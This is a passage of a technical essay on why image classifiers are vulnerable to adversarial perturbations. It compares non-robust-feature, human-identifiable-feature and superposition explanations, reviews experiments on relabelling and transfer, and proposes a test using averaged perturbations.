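If the two effects are equally strong, generation supplies nine times as much information as masking. With fixed targets, masking only makes the misleading dog fainter in an image labelled "frog". However, Menn and colleagues measured generation less well than masking, and their photographic examples of it involve only similar classes. The relabelling experiment with random targets, by contrast, used every CIFAR-10 class as a target for every other.

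The perturbations also came from a single ResNet-50 and were too small to notice. This weakens the reply less than it might seem, because training can combine evidence from many images. If a perturbation towards "frog" changes a given pixel by 0.009 in every image, and the photographs themselves vary at that pixel with a standard deviation of 0.25, the change in one image is about 4% of the ordinary variation. Averaging 5,000 images with the same label reduces that variation to 0.0035, which is less than half the size of the change. A new network could therefore learn a frog-like pattern that nobody could see in any single image, but it could learn a meaningless pattern just as easily.

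Three results suggest that ordinary visible features explain only a small part of the learning. In one, Goh measured how much a network could learn from robust features that had leaked into the perturbations with random targets. According to Ilyas and colleagues, these leaked features gave only a small amount of test accuracy. Robust features are the closest thing to visible features that anyone has measured in this experiment, though the two are not the same.

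The control with the robust network also counts against the reply. Large targeted attacks on robust networks produce features that people can recognize, but when the perturbations had a length of 0.5, the new networks learned far less from the robust network's perturbations than from the ordinary network's. Perturbations this small can apparently contain only a little of the features that a robust network uses.

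The result with fixed targets is the hardest to reconcile with the reply. If the perturbation added only a faint copy of a frog's ordinary outline to an image of a dog, the dog's outline would be much stronger, and a network using outlines would learn to call dogs frogs. For the network to learn from the faint pattern instead, the perturbation must change that pattern by an amount comparable to its natural variation between images. A pattern that such a small perturbation can change this much is non-robust. The reply can therefore explain the result only if the recognisable features are also non-robust.

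### Patterns that are both fragile and visible

A feature could be both non-robust and human-identifiable, because these are separate properties. A feature is non-robust if a small change can reverse its effect on the prediction. It is human-identifiable if a person can recognise it, which may depend on whether the person sees it within a photograph or alone and enlarged.

A faint fish-shaped pattern could distinguish two classes of small colour images, each with 3,072 pixel values. In one class, the values inside the fish outline average 0.005 higher than usual and those outside average 0.005 lower. The other class shows the reverse. All the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A classifier that adds up the evidence from every value is right about 92% of the time. Shifting each value by 0.009 towards the other class's pattern produces a perturbation with a Euclidean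 length of 0.5 and reduces accuracy to about 13%.

This pattern is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition above. Nobody would notice it in a photograph, where the other variation is 40 times larger, but if the perturbation were viewed alone and amplified, it would clearly be shaped like a fish. The two accounts would then describe the same perturbation in different ways.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a similar overlap. It describes some non-robust features as small, highly predictive patterns that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with the patterns of robust features. Speckle that occurs mainly along the edge of a fin would be an example. Other non-robust features respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to robust features. A perturbation that changes entangled features could trace the object without containing anything a person would call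 a fin, while one that changes only artefacts should show no trace of the object.

The accounts still differ on how often non-robust features are also human-identifiable. Ilyas and colleagues expect non-robust features to be generally incomprehensible to people, while Menn and colleagues regard human-identifiable features as an important cause of the errors.

### Perturbations that use no features of the data

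Some perturbations may fit neither account. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. These examples did not transfer, and a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. They show that non-robust features do not cause every adversarial example, though they don't refute the relabelling result.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls perturbations adversarial bugs if they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights without adding or removing features of the data. The relabelling experiment can't show how common these bugs are, because even if half of a perturbation's effect on the ResNet-50 it was made to fool came from a blind spot, the new network could still learn from the other half.

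Bugs might partly explain why single-model perturbations are much more effective against their own network than against others. Averaging perturbations over many networks should largely remove the effects of these bugs.

### Superposition as a cause of vulnerability

Both main accounts describe patterns in images. Work from 2025 instead examines how a network's layers store features. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, and many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more than 512 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

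Overlap causes interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with all directions of length 1, then reading out feature $j$ gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If a target feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, raising each of those by 0.05 raises the target's readout by 0.5, even though the target feature hasn't changed. This attack would add faint traces of 100 unrelated things to the image, which would probably look like noise.

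In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. These results show that superposition and vulnerability affect each other, but only in small artificial networks.

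For real networks the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ResNet-18 networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. It did so more accurately for robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the account by Ilyas and colleagues may offer one. If robust networks stop using fragile features, there is simply less for the autoencoder to rebuild. (The paper also gives the last stage of ResNet-18 as 2,048 numbers wide, although it has only 512, so the description of the networks may contain a mistake.)

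Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under an attack with many steps, as the interference account predicts. However, an autoencoder might need more features for any unusual input, so a comparison with random noise of the same size would have been useful.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap between features more directly. They built an artificial task in which they could compute the true class after any perturbation, and made the network pass information through a layer whose width they varied. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, they made 1,000 attempts and found no adversarial example that left the true class unchanged, but narrower layers made attacks possible.

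The perturbations also closely matched those their theory predicted, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and an attack on a linear network should follow this gradient whether or not features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise cautions that an attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of vulnerability.

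The researchers then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. When an attack changed the classification from truck to car, it also lowered the logit for horse and raised the one for ship. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The theory therefore worked best on a network that classified poorly, since accuracy on clean images was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten.

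A narrow layer isn't necessary. Without one, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. ImageNet networks may also have overlapping class directions without being designed to, since ResNet-18 computes 1,000 logits from 512 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary.

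Gorton and Lewis argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute fragility mainly to the data. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling result by proposing that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A new network could then apply what it learned from these perturbations to clean images only if its features overlapped in a similar way.

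### Three explanations of transfer

All three accounts explain transfer by something that networks share. Menn and colleagues attribute transfer to recognisable features, such as the shape of a shark, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to fragile patterns in the data. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to a shared arrangement of features, which causes the same interference in each network.

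Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training five network designs on the CIFAR-10 images with fixed targets. They also measured how often perturbations from the original ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each design. The designs that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool, even when counting only attacks that reached the target class. We would expect this if the networks shared features, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningless to people. The comparison also included only five designs, and those similar to ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for other reasons.

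The superposition account has the most controlled evidence, but that evidence comes only from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to occur together and compared 45 pairs of networks under each condition. With unrelated inputs, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single overall pattern linked all the inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Interference that pushes one network towards the wrong class can push a differently arranged network away from it, which may help explain why targeted attacks on photographs transfer so poorly.

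Poor transfer may be compatible with the relabelling result, because a target pattern too weak to change another network's prediction could still be enough for a new network to learn from. Other networks seldom recognise the target in a perturbation, but an attack has to succeed on one image against a network whose weights are already fixed. Training can combine weak evidence from thousands of images and adjust the weights to fit it.

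### What averaging should reveal

The accounts make more clearly different predictions about the average of many networks' perturbations. If networks share fragile patterns that people can't interpret, averaging should make those patterns clearer but no more recognisable. The outlines in the averaged untargeted perturbations are evidence against this strict version of the non-robust-feature account, but they are compatible with the formal definition, which allows a fragile feature to have any appearance.

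Ilyas and colleagues would probably object to the averaging itself. They argue that methods designed to make a network's explanations more readable, including SmoothGrad, hide features that are predictive and matter to the network. Averaging over networks might also hide such features. However, it should preserve any fragile patterns the networks share, so it can hide those only by making other structure more prominent.

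If superposition arranges features differently in each network, the interference between features should mostly cancel when perturbations are averaged across networks. In the example with 100 overlapping features, the most efficient perturbation would put half its squared length into the target feature and half into unrelated ones. Averaging over networks with different overlaps would keep the target part and shrink the unrelated part. This would fit the proposal by Menn and colleagues that noise hides recognisable features, and would explain where some of that noise comes from.

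If the data cause networks to form similar arrangements, as the vision transformer results suggest, some of the interference should remain after averaging. An averaged perturbation from truck to car might also contain traces of a ship and a negative of a horse. Neither preprint tested for classes other than the original and the target, but a recognition test with all ten class names could check for them.

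Repeating the relabelling experiment with averaged perturbations would test the reply by Menn and colleagues more directly. Researchers could average targeted perturbations over the 66 CIFAR-10 source models, scale each average to a length of 0.5, and ask people to name the target class from the perturbation alone. They could then train one network on the images whose targets people recognised and another on images whose targets nobody recognised. Both sets would have the same number of images and the same mix of classes. If both networks classified clean images equally well, learning from perturbations would not depend on features that people can see.
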